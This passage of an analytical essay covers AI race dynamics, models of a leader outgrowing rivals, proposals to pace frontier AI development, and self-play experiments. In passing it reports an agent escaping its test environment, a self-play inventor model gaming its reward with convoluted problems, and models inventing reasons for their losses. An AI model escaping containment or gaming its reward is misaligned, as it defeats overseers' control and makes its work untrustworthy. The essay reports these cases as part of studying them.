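But denial's poor results against an explosion partly reflect how Sytsma defined the policy. Even strong denial lowers λ_T by only 0.06, for example from 0.3 to 0.24. A policy that cut off most of the computing power the leader uses for research might do much more. However, the model lets the follower act without losing anything or facing retaliation, and a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income might not control anything the leader needs.

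Sytsma also concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but the simulations only partly support this. In runs with an explosion, strong denial prevented the extreme gap about a quarter of the time when it began early, twice as often as when it began at a fivefold gap. In runs without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well at each of the earlier starting points, and going from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate.

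### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. If it can't, AI adds less to output as long as people still do much of the work, so a lead in deployment takes longer to become a lead in income. In Appendix B, Sytsma finds that this effect disappears once AI does most of the work. But the appendix's equations cover only cases where AI and people are fairly good substitutes. If production needed both, extra AI would eventually add almost nothing, and the supply of human workers would cap what the leader could gain from deployment. The leader could then get much richer only by improving its technology.

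The model also assumes that no one loses control of their AI. If the leader's AI started pursuing its own goals, the leading bloc's income would no longer show who was ahead. The model has no ceiling on growth and no third country that could help the follower. Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, some runaway leads would settle at a very large but finite size.

The blocs in the model also don't trade goods with each other. Trade could let the follower share in the leader's growth, or give the leader the supplies it needs to pull away.

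### Outgrowing the world without attacking it

In a 2025 Forethought essay, Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow all the others, first without trade and then with it. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more of them, which raises output further, and growth may keep accelerating. Without trade or copying, the leader would eventually produce more than 99% of world output. In the LessWrong version, he gives an example of how a modest lead could grow. An economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If both economies later double every two years and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

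Trade affects whether one country can outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all the other countries traded freely with each other, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest under these conditions. Davidson finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar gain relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 70%. The comparison is weak, though, because Britain started from 1% and had far more room to grow. Davidson's stronger argument is that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

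No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would be expensive. Davidson argues that the loss would be temporary. If output fell to a third of its previous level everywhere, the leader would keep its share of the world economy, and output would soon recover because the economy would be doubling every year or faster. But a country without its own advanced chip factories could lose much more than its rivals, and during a takeoff it could lose the lead after even a short interruption.

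Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. If several American companies had the best AI, they would earn the most by selling its services abroad, where most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are. An American AI might show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. Most of the profit might go to America if there were only one AI company, but several would undercut one another, and the German firms might keep most of it. Competition among the leading country's own companies would then spread its technology abroad and limit its lead, even if no foreign AI came close to matching theirs.

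The government could ban such sales, but that would make the country poorer in the short run and might lead customers to buy from Chinese companies instead. Davidson thinks a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks the most likely route is an alliance that extends today's restrictions on chip exports.

In the discussion on LessWrong, Kokotajlo repeated his argument that copying wouldn't speed up along with the technology. He said human engineers abroad would still need months or years to take apart and reproduce a new product, which would be obsolete by then. Davidson replied that those engineers would have AI to help them. However, Kokotajlo was assuming that the leader's rivals would have no comparable AI for at least several months. He agreed that if everyone had similar AI, copying might speed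 up almost as much as invention.

Davidson conceded that a six-month lead could matter a lot in a very fast explosion. He estimated that it might give the leader a millionfold advantage in effective computing power, or roughly a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. A follower using six-month-old AI to copy the leader could then easily be too slow. But software can't improve forever, and once it reaches its limits, the follower's AI should become nearly as good as the leader's. If building up industry takes many more years, the follower still has time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the industrial buildup to overlap with the software explosion, so that the leader would already have more than half of the industry that matters for future growth.

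They also disagreed about suppliers. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI would find a way around this, such as by buying the company or hiring away its suppliers. Davidson expected any such workaround to take months, which is a long time when the lead is only six months.

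A single company would find it harder than a country to outgrow the rest of the world. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. The company needs nine doublings to overtake everyone else, so if its monopoly lasts nine more months, its robots and factories have to double every month. Davidson estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AGI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that it could be faster. A $100,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $50,000-a-year employee could pay for itself in under six months, and fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, which suggests that much faster growth is physically possible. Even at six months per doubling, the company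 would need four and a half years.

Davidson later decided that he should have looked at how quickly robots can multiply at the end of the software explosion, rather than earlier, because the company would by then have much better AI to design them. That made success more plausible, but he still thought it unlikely.

Even a country that outgrew everyone else might not stay ahead, because the others could catch up once technology reaches its limits. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it is still far ahead. Far more energy is available there than on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy. A country with 90% of world output might claim about 90% of the solar system, and the others would stay behind even after they had copied all its technology.

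## Whether rivalry slows or speeds progress as a whole

A leader can pull away from its rivals whether AI as a whole is advancing quickly or slowly. The overall pace still matters because it determines how much time people have to make self-improving AI safe, whoever builds it first.

Rivalry both slows and speeds progress. Rival projects divide the available chips and researchers, and if they keep their results secret, they have to repeat each other's work. But rivals also attract investment, and the fear of falling behind gives them a reason to hand more of their research to AI and spend less time on safety. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, takes the common view that "competition drives progress". That is true only if the effects that speed progress outweigh those that slow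 it.

### Splitting the computing power

The models that Ord reviews describe research by AI with this equation:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r with k and r written out. C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. As before, A is the AI's efficiency, λ reflects duplicated work and β reflects ideas getting harder to find.

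Suppose four equally good projects divide the world's computing power for AI research equally and keep everything secret. Each has a quarter of the computing power, so it moves at 4^(−λ) times the speed of a single project that uses all of it. If λ is 0.5, that is half the speed. In the worst case, all four projects discover the same things, so having four of them doesn't make up for the lost speed.

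Rivalry may also increase the world's total computing power for AI research. If it doubles the total, each project has half of what the pooled project would have had, and moves at about 0.71 times that project's speed.

| λ | Four secretive projects, same total computing power | Total doubles | Total quadruples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

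Splitting the work slows progress least when λ is small, because a huge project would then waste much of its extra labour anyway. But whatever λ is, competition has to quadruple total resources before any of the four projects moves as fast as the pooled project. Nobody knows how much of today's spending on AI is due to rivalry. Developers also push up the price of chips by bidding against one another, so twice the spending buys less than twice the computing power.

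Leaks make up for some of the loss. If a third of each project's work also benefits the other three, each project can draw on half the world's research labour instead of a quarter, and with λ at 0.5 its speed rises from 0.5 to 0.71. If computing power also doubled, the four projects would return to the pooled speed. Separate projects may also try a wider range of approaches, while a single project could put all its effort into the wrong one. The equation doesn't account for this advantage.

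Neglecting safety speeds up research only slightly if it frees up nothing but computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that puts 64% of its computing power into capabilities research and 4% into other research, such as safety. Moving all of that 4% to capabilities would raise C by about 6% and, with λ at 0.5, progress by only about 3%. Skipping safety tests can speed up research much more, because tests take time. A company that cuts a two-month review out of a six-month generation finishes each generation in two-thirds of the time.

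So far, rivalry has changed only the coefficient δC^λ, which sets the pace of growth. The exponent, 1 + λ − β, determines whether growth is explosive, and it doesn't depend on the number of projects. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the exponent is 1.25. If the pooled project's curve would then turn vertical after four years, the curves of four secretive projects would turn vertical after eight, or after 5.7 if rivalry doubled the total computing power. If β were 0.75 instead, the exponent would be 0.75, and growth would never become explosive for either the pooled project or the four rivals.

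In this model, rivalry can delay an explosion but can't prevent one unless research requires something beyond a smaller project's means, such as a training run of some minimum size.

The equation also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) includes it by combining labour and experiments into a single measure of research effort. A project with a quarter of both has a quarter of the effort, so it still moves at 4^(−λ) times the pooled speed. But the need for computing power makes an intelligence explosion harder to reach, because AI researchers may become too numerous for the experiments that can be run.

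Whether a shortage of experiments prevents an explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra labour can replace missing experiments. If σ is above 1, the shortage doesn't change the condition for an explosion. If σ is below 1, the shortage caps research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

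They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. A version based on total research computing power gave 2.58, which allows an explosion. Another version, based on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and almost rules an explosion out. Both versions use only 27 data points and assume that every company's research computing power was always a third of what it used for training.

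### How a race affects safety

How much safety a developer gives up depends partly on its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, c, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins the race. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

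Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. The race depends mostly on skill when μ is large, but a weak team can win by cutting corners when μ is small.

The simplest case is one where nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If all the teams choose the same level of safety, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has taken an extra risk of ε for nothing. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

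s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

If this exceeds 1, the teams take every precaution. More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking a risk.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the weaker teams take more risks. If every team's capability is known to all, the strongest team still wins, but it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. At that level, the runner-up can't gain by cutting its own safety further.

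The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum, e = 1:

| What teams know | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. When capabilities are public, this is because more teams shrink the leader's average lead over the second-best team. With n teams, that lead is μ/(n + 1), so it falls from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth with five. The exception in the table is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

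Knowledge also adds danger in the model, where it is always safest if no team knows anything. But when enmity is low and μ is small, public information (each team knows about its rivals as well as itself) can be safer than private information (each team knows only about itself).

A close rival may keep the leader from dominating everyone else, but in the model it also leaves the leader less room for precautions. The model doesn't show how much this speeds up AI, because it has no measure of time. It also covers only one race, so a team can't copy the winner or catch up in a later generation.

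### Rivals that speed one another up

Rivals that learn from one another may have a stronger feedback loop together than any of them has alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes how this could happen.

Burtsev begins with one developer and asks whether a small improvement in its AI leads to further improvements that are at least as large. An epidemic works in a similar way, growing only if each patient infects more than one other person on average. The equivalent number for AI is

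R = χ · a / σ

Here a is how much improvements in AI raise research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment. σ is the rate at which progress gets harder, and is unrelated to Whitfill and Wu's σ. Improvements are self-reinforcing if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

If χ, a and σ were constant and improvements took effect immediately, R would be above 1 exactly when χ·a is greater than σ. This matches the condition in the research equation that λ is greater than β, with χ·a in place of λ and σ in place of β. As in that equation, more effort speeds up progress without changing whether it feeds on itself. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence that R is above 1, since a developer may just be spending more.

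When there are several developers, each one gains partly from the others' improvements. For example, two labs might each have an R of 0.8 on their own and gain another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Burtsev puts such numbers in a matrix and uses its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, as the R of the whole network. Here that is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, so improvements that would die out in either lab alone would grow in the two together.

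So the exponent stays the same only if rivals keep their improvements secret. Suppose a lab's progress is proportional to A^0.9 for its own AI multiplied by A^0.3 for its rival's. If the rival's AI doesn't improve, the exponent is 0.9, which is too low for an explosion, but if both improve together it is 1.2, which is high enough for one. A single merged lab would presumably get the same feedback, because all the improvements would be its own. The example therefore shows that an explosion can happen when improvements leak between rivals even if it couldn't happen in isolation, but it doesn't show that rivalry leads to faster progress than cooperation.

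Burtsev simulates three kinds of competition. He places AGI at 0.5 and ASI (artificial superintelligence) at 0.8 on a scale from today's AI (0) to the limit of current methods (1). Effort is relative to a reference case, and the delay is the time before an improvement makes research more productive. Times are counted from 2026 until the first developer reaches AGI or ASI.

| Configuration | Feedback | Effort | Delay | AGI | ASI | From AGI to ASI |
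| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed labs | Strong inside each lab, little exchange | 1 | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 16.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Open ecosystem | Weaker inside each developer, strong exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 years | 12.6 years | 2.8 years |
| Global competition | Uneven exchange between blocs | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 years | 13.4 years | 4.5 years |

AGI arrives around 2035 or 2036 in all three cases, and ASI between 2038 and 2043. The open ecosystem gets from AGI to ASI fastest, even though it involves the least effort. Global competition reaches AGI about nine months before the open ecosystem does, but reaches ASI about ten months after it.

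Burtsev calls all the parameters illustrative, and the dates have little value as forecasts. He set the basic speed of progress so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without any feedback, in line with surveys of experts, and no data yet establish how strong the feedback is. The order of the three cases is also hard to interpret because effort, delay and exchange all change at once. Burtsev doesn't simulate a single pooled developer or divide a fixed supply of effort among the rivals. The simulations are better suited to comparing kinds of rivalry than to finding out whether rivalry slows progress.

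His result about delays is more general. The growth rate of a self-amplifying improvement can't exceed (ln R)/τ, where τ is the delay, however much effort developers put in. Halving the delay doubles this limit, so a race that shortens testing could matter more in the long run than one that only increases spending.

### Attempts to agree on a slower pace

Developers that would all prefer to go slower may still race if none of them trusts the others to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma between two countries to describe how supporters of racing see the problem. If both countries hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing is the better choice for each country whatever the other does.

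Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, partly because racing makes a catastrophe more likely for the winner as well. If that risk lowered the lone racer's score from 4 to 2.5, for example, a country would do best to hold back if its rival did too, but still to race if its rival raced. An agreement to hold back could then last, provided each side could see that the other was keeping to it.

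On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed an agreement of this kind between developers. It would set limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human ability, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human capabilities grow.

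Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't give a level for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or say what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The proposal does explain that OpenAI wants the rules to be shared so that cautious developers don't fall behind. In September the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment.

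The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, which developers try to reduce in the first and largest stage of training.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in November. In an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing competitors' positions can make a race more dangerous. But developers need that knowledge to keep to a common limit.

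Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable and developers can game it. He also says a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and follow instructions.

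Good evidence supports the first of these objections. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If these scores are from Epoch AI's index, where the top score has risen about 14 points a year, the 22-point gap equals more than a year and a half of progress.

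In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace. It might slow progress less than that, because developers would put more work into methods the cap doesn't restrict. Ivanov isn't sure that the estimate applies to closed models.

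Developers could also cheat outright. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would easily notice this trick but might miss subtler ones, so auditors would need to be able to inspect training data and methods.

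A bigger problem is that developers could keep looking for better training methods while the limit was in force, and those methods could leak to other developers. If the limit rose, or if one company decided to break it, the unused methods would allow a sudden jump back towards the old trend. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because even a temporary delay would provide more time, and developers could improve the standard later. But they would prefer a proposal that also restricted research into better methods.

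Larsen and Dean's proposal does this more directly by capping the share of computing power that goes into capabilities research, with independent auditors to check it. The cap reduces C in the research equation. The company in their example would go from 64% to 15%, leaving it with a little under a quarter of its previous research computing power. With λ at 0.5, it would move at about half its previous speed, much like one of the four secretive projects. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

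Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow AI self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, a wait that could grow over time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

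If a compulsory wait applied to every round of improvement, no generation could be shorter than the wait, and Ord's result would rule out a vertical curve, which splitting computing power can't do. A 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year, which leaves room for a great deal of progress. Anthropic's rule is narrower, since it covers only models that advance the frontier and lets older models continue the research in the meantime.

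The effect of the wait depends on how long a generation takes. In Burtsev's reference case, the delay is half a year, and adding a 14-day wait to it would lower the limit on self-amplifying growth by about 7%. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lower it by 25% to 33%. If the delay had shrunk to a month, a 14-day wait would lower the limit by almost a third.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, and calls even that assumption optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of the waits that Amodei wants in law would total 12 to 18 months. One would expect such a gap from a company that fears losing ground by waiting alone.

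Any of these limits would also have to cover developers in other countries. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If American developers stopped at a limit for longer than that and Chinese developers kept going, the Chinese developers could take the lead. They might need more than seven months, though, because they would no longer have newer American models to copy.

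## What happens when AI systems are trained against each other

It is hard to tell how much of the AI industry's pace comes from rivalry, because spending, chips and ideas all change at once. Researchers have more control when they make AI systems compete in an experiment. They can test a system at any point against opponents that never change, which shows whether it is improving even when its rivals improve just as fast.

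When competitors all improve but none gets ahead, biologists call it the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in one place. If foxes get faster, the slow rabbits die and the fast ones breed, until both species are faster than their ancestors but the foxes catch about as many rabbits as before.

Researchers create a similar pressure with self-play, in which an AI learns by playing against copies of itself. Its opponent improves whenever it does, so the game never becomes too easy. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models this way on tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game, and compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

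| Training step | Self-play: win rate against itself 16 steps earlier | Fixed opponent: win rate against Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 52.3% | 0% |
| 128 | 51.7% | 37.5% |
| 384 | 50.9% | 62.5% |

Self-play on the three games raised a small Qwen model's average on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training against Gemini helped less, even though the win rates in the last column show far more progress than those from self-play. The model facing Gemini found weaknesses it could exploit and then stopped improving on the tests. The small edges in the middle column can also add up. If the model gained an edge of about that size every 16 steps, and no edge cancelled another, the final version would beat the first about four times in five.

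Competition doesn't account for all of the gain. A Qwen model that only imitated 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7%, which gave it more than half of the improvement. Self-play did little for a model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, raising its average from 60.4% to 61.8%.

### Early contests and the problem of cycles

The best-known early demonstration is *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored when no seeker could see any of them, the seekers scored otherwise, and neither team earned points for using the objects.

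After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps away in advance. By 380 million games, the seekers had discovered a quirk of the simulated physics that let them stand on a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

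The scores couldn't show whether the agents were still improving, since one team's gain was always the other's loss. So Baker and colleagues gave the hide-and-seek agents five tests and compared them with untrained agents and with agents trained only to explore. The hide-and-seek agents did better than both on three of the five, by small margins. Their memory improved as the contest went on, but their skill at moving boxes in the tests showed no clear trend. The researchers expected no new stages of strategy after the sixth, because the arena left little else to discover.

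Competitors can also keep beating their latest rival without getting any better. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always counters the opponent's last strategy goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. StarCraft II, a war game with many such loops, was a hard test for self-play. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues dealt with the loops by training a league of 12 agents. Three were meant to become good all-round players, and the other nine searched for weaknesses in those three or in the league as a whole. The researchers also kept old versions of the agents as opponents, so the league had almost 900 players by the end of its 44 days.

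The newest versions mostly dominated the old ones, and the main agents also improved against test opponents from outside the league. The final system, AlphaStar, ranked above 99.8% of human players, up from 84% before league training. In a smaller experiment, pure self-play produced an agent that was almost as strong against test opponents but forgot how to beat earlier versions of itself. Its win rate against the earlier version it found hardest to beat averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that kept training against old opponents. The gains from competition also depended on a good starting point. Agents that had never learned from human games reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method.

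*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation of when rivalry leads to lasting progress. It pictures a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle. Few cycles remain near the upper tip, where the best players are, and the stronger player usually wins.

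The loops at lower skill levels can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains one with at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player uses its first stones to signal which strategy it is following, then wins or resigns according to a list fixed in advance. No sensible player would do this, but it shows how many strategies a system could cycle through without improving overall.

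They then simulated learning in nine real games and several artificial ones. Small groups of competing strategies cycled without making lasting progress. In the real games, groups above a critical size nearly always reached the strongest strategy. In some of the artificial games, no group was large enough to do so. Two AIs that each trained only to beat the other's latest version would be like the smallest groups, and could keep training without becoming much more capable.

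### Language models that write competing programs

Language models have made it possible to run such contests with computer code, which is closer to the work of AI development. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to make one another crash. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote the programs and proposed changes to them, and the researchers kept the versions that performed best.

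The researchers first evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the human programs, but the average program, which had learned to beat one opponent, managed only 27.9%. The researchers then ran the Red Queen version, where every new program had to fight all the previous winners, and repeated it from 96 different starting points. They tested the winners on 317 human programs that weren't part of the contest.

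The winners beat or tied with a growing share of human programs from round to round, and one of the best programs beat 80% of them. Progress slowed, partly because of the experiment's design. By the tenth round, the newest rival is only one of ten opponents and hardly changes the task. Loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A were 77% rarer when programs faced up to ten past winners than when they faced only the latest. Programs from separate runs grew more alike in behaviour but not in code, which fits the narrow upper part of Czarnecki's spinning top.

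Winning programs served as material for the next round, but GPT-4.1 mini itself never changed, so it didn't get better at writing programs. The contest is therefore a good test of whether rivalry produces general skill, but it provides little evidence about recursive self-improvement.

In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), the models had more control. Eight language models competed in pairs across six games, including Core War and poker. In each of a tournament's 15 rounds, both models edited their own programs, the programs played each other, and the models received the game records. The researchers ran 1,680 tournaments.

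Models found it hard to win again after a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest, won 71% of rounds overall but less than a third of rounds after a loss, and under 15% after five losses in a row. Some of this drop occurs because losses are more common against strong opponents. But Yang and colleagues also saw models invent reasons for their losses and make changes without testing them, while their code became messier.

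To compare models against a fixed standard, they ranked human-written programs for two of the games, 58 for one and 264 for the other, and had models work their way up each ranking. No model reached the top of either. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may well recover from defeats better.

In one of two side experiments, three models could read the code their opponent had used in the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at it in 99.3% of rounds, yet its win rate fell by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5 looked in only 12.8% of rounds, and its win rate rose by 7.8 points. Access to a rival's work therefore isn't enough for a model to catch up if it can't use that work well.

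In the other, six models played Core War at once. The winner changed from one round to the next 48.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% in two-player contests. Some increase is expected, because if winners were picked at random, they would change half the time with two players and five-sixths of the time with six. Even relative to those rates, the winner changed more often with six players.

### Models that set tasks for one another

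In another form of self-play, one model invents problems and a second model solves them. The inventor earns a reward for problems that the solver can solve only some of the time. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that the inventor learns to game this reward, although in principle the two models could keep improving each other forever.

The study used mathematical theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof, and measured progress by how many problems in a fixed set of 3,323 the solver had solved at least once. Over a long run, the inventor began producing long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the real problems. The convoluted statements were hard enough to earn the reward but taught the solver little.

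The researchers fixed this by asking the inventor for easier problems related to ones the solver hadn't yet solved, and by having a third copy of the model score them for relevance and clarity. A curve fitted to the results levels off at 67.1% of problems solved, about 7 points above ordinary reinforcement learning. The scoring contributed only 1.6 of those points. When the researchers removed both the scoring and the link to unsolved problems, self-play did no better than training without it. The inventor still made plenty of difficult problems, but they didn't help the solver improve.

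The trained model, which has 7 billion parameters, eventually solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. The comparison favors the small model because it made about 1,600 attempts at each problem over 200 rounds of training, while the large model made four.

Other studies have found similar limits. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), a model's average score on four benchmarks stopped rising after the third of six rounds. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes inventors that return to the same kinds of question every few rounds, although each batch looks varied. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that solvers can also become repetitive, giving less varied answers as training goes on, which leaves fewer new approaches to learn from. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), a model that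 has learned all it can from its own signals only reinforces its existing habits if training continues. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), cites evidence that collapse is the normal outcome unless something filters the training data and ties the rewards to reality.

The most promising counterexample is *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), which started with two untrained networks and no human data. One network, the generator, writes short computer programs, and the other, the learner, tries to predict their output. The researchers chose to reward output that pushes the learner further in the direction it has recently been improving. They had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but random noise is as hard to predict as anything and teaches the learner nothing.

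The learner became better at predicting real text, images and music, none of which it had trained on. Its error, L, followed the curve

L = E + b·C^(−α)

where C is the computing power used, E is a floor, and b and α are constants fitted to the results. Each halving of the error above the floor takes the same multiple of computing power, so gains get more expensive but never stop. Programs drawn at random gave much slower progress. The generator improved as well. When the researchers trained new learners from scratch on its output, those that received material from later in its training did better.

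The networks were tiny, with fewer than 25 million parameters, so the curve may not hold for larger ones. Cowsik and colleagues also point out that self-play can teach general patterns, such as repetition and nesting, but a system has to get facts about the world from the world itself. The generator is closer to a teacher than a rival, because its reward depends on the learner making progress.

### From set contests to AI research

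*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to competing AI researchers. Its agents rewrite the code that gives a language model its tools and instructions. Such searches normally use a fixed test to choose which rewrites to keep. Here, AI reviewers also judge the agents' work, and better reviewers replace old ones during the search. A new reviewer has to perform well on examples that people have already labelled, which stops the agents and reviewers from drifting away from human judgments together.

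For programming, the researchers compared this search with one that used only the fixed test. They scored the best agent from each on tasks that neither search had used. Both searches ran on GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra with a standard setup | Best agent, fixed test only | Best agent, improving reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
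| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The search with the fixed test stopped finding better agents, while the one with improving reviewers kept finding them. But the benefit shrinks from 13 points at low effort to less than 3 at high effort, so the model could also get much of the gain by thinking for longer. GPT-6 Astra itself did not change, and Ord doubts that such rewrites can go far on their own.

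Iacob and colleagues also had agents write scientific papers. With improving reviewers, a separate panel of AI judges accepted 40.5% of the papers, up from 21.8%. Writing papers is closer to research than playing Core War is, but a paper that convinces AI judges doesn't necessarily contain a discovery.

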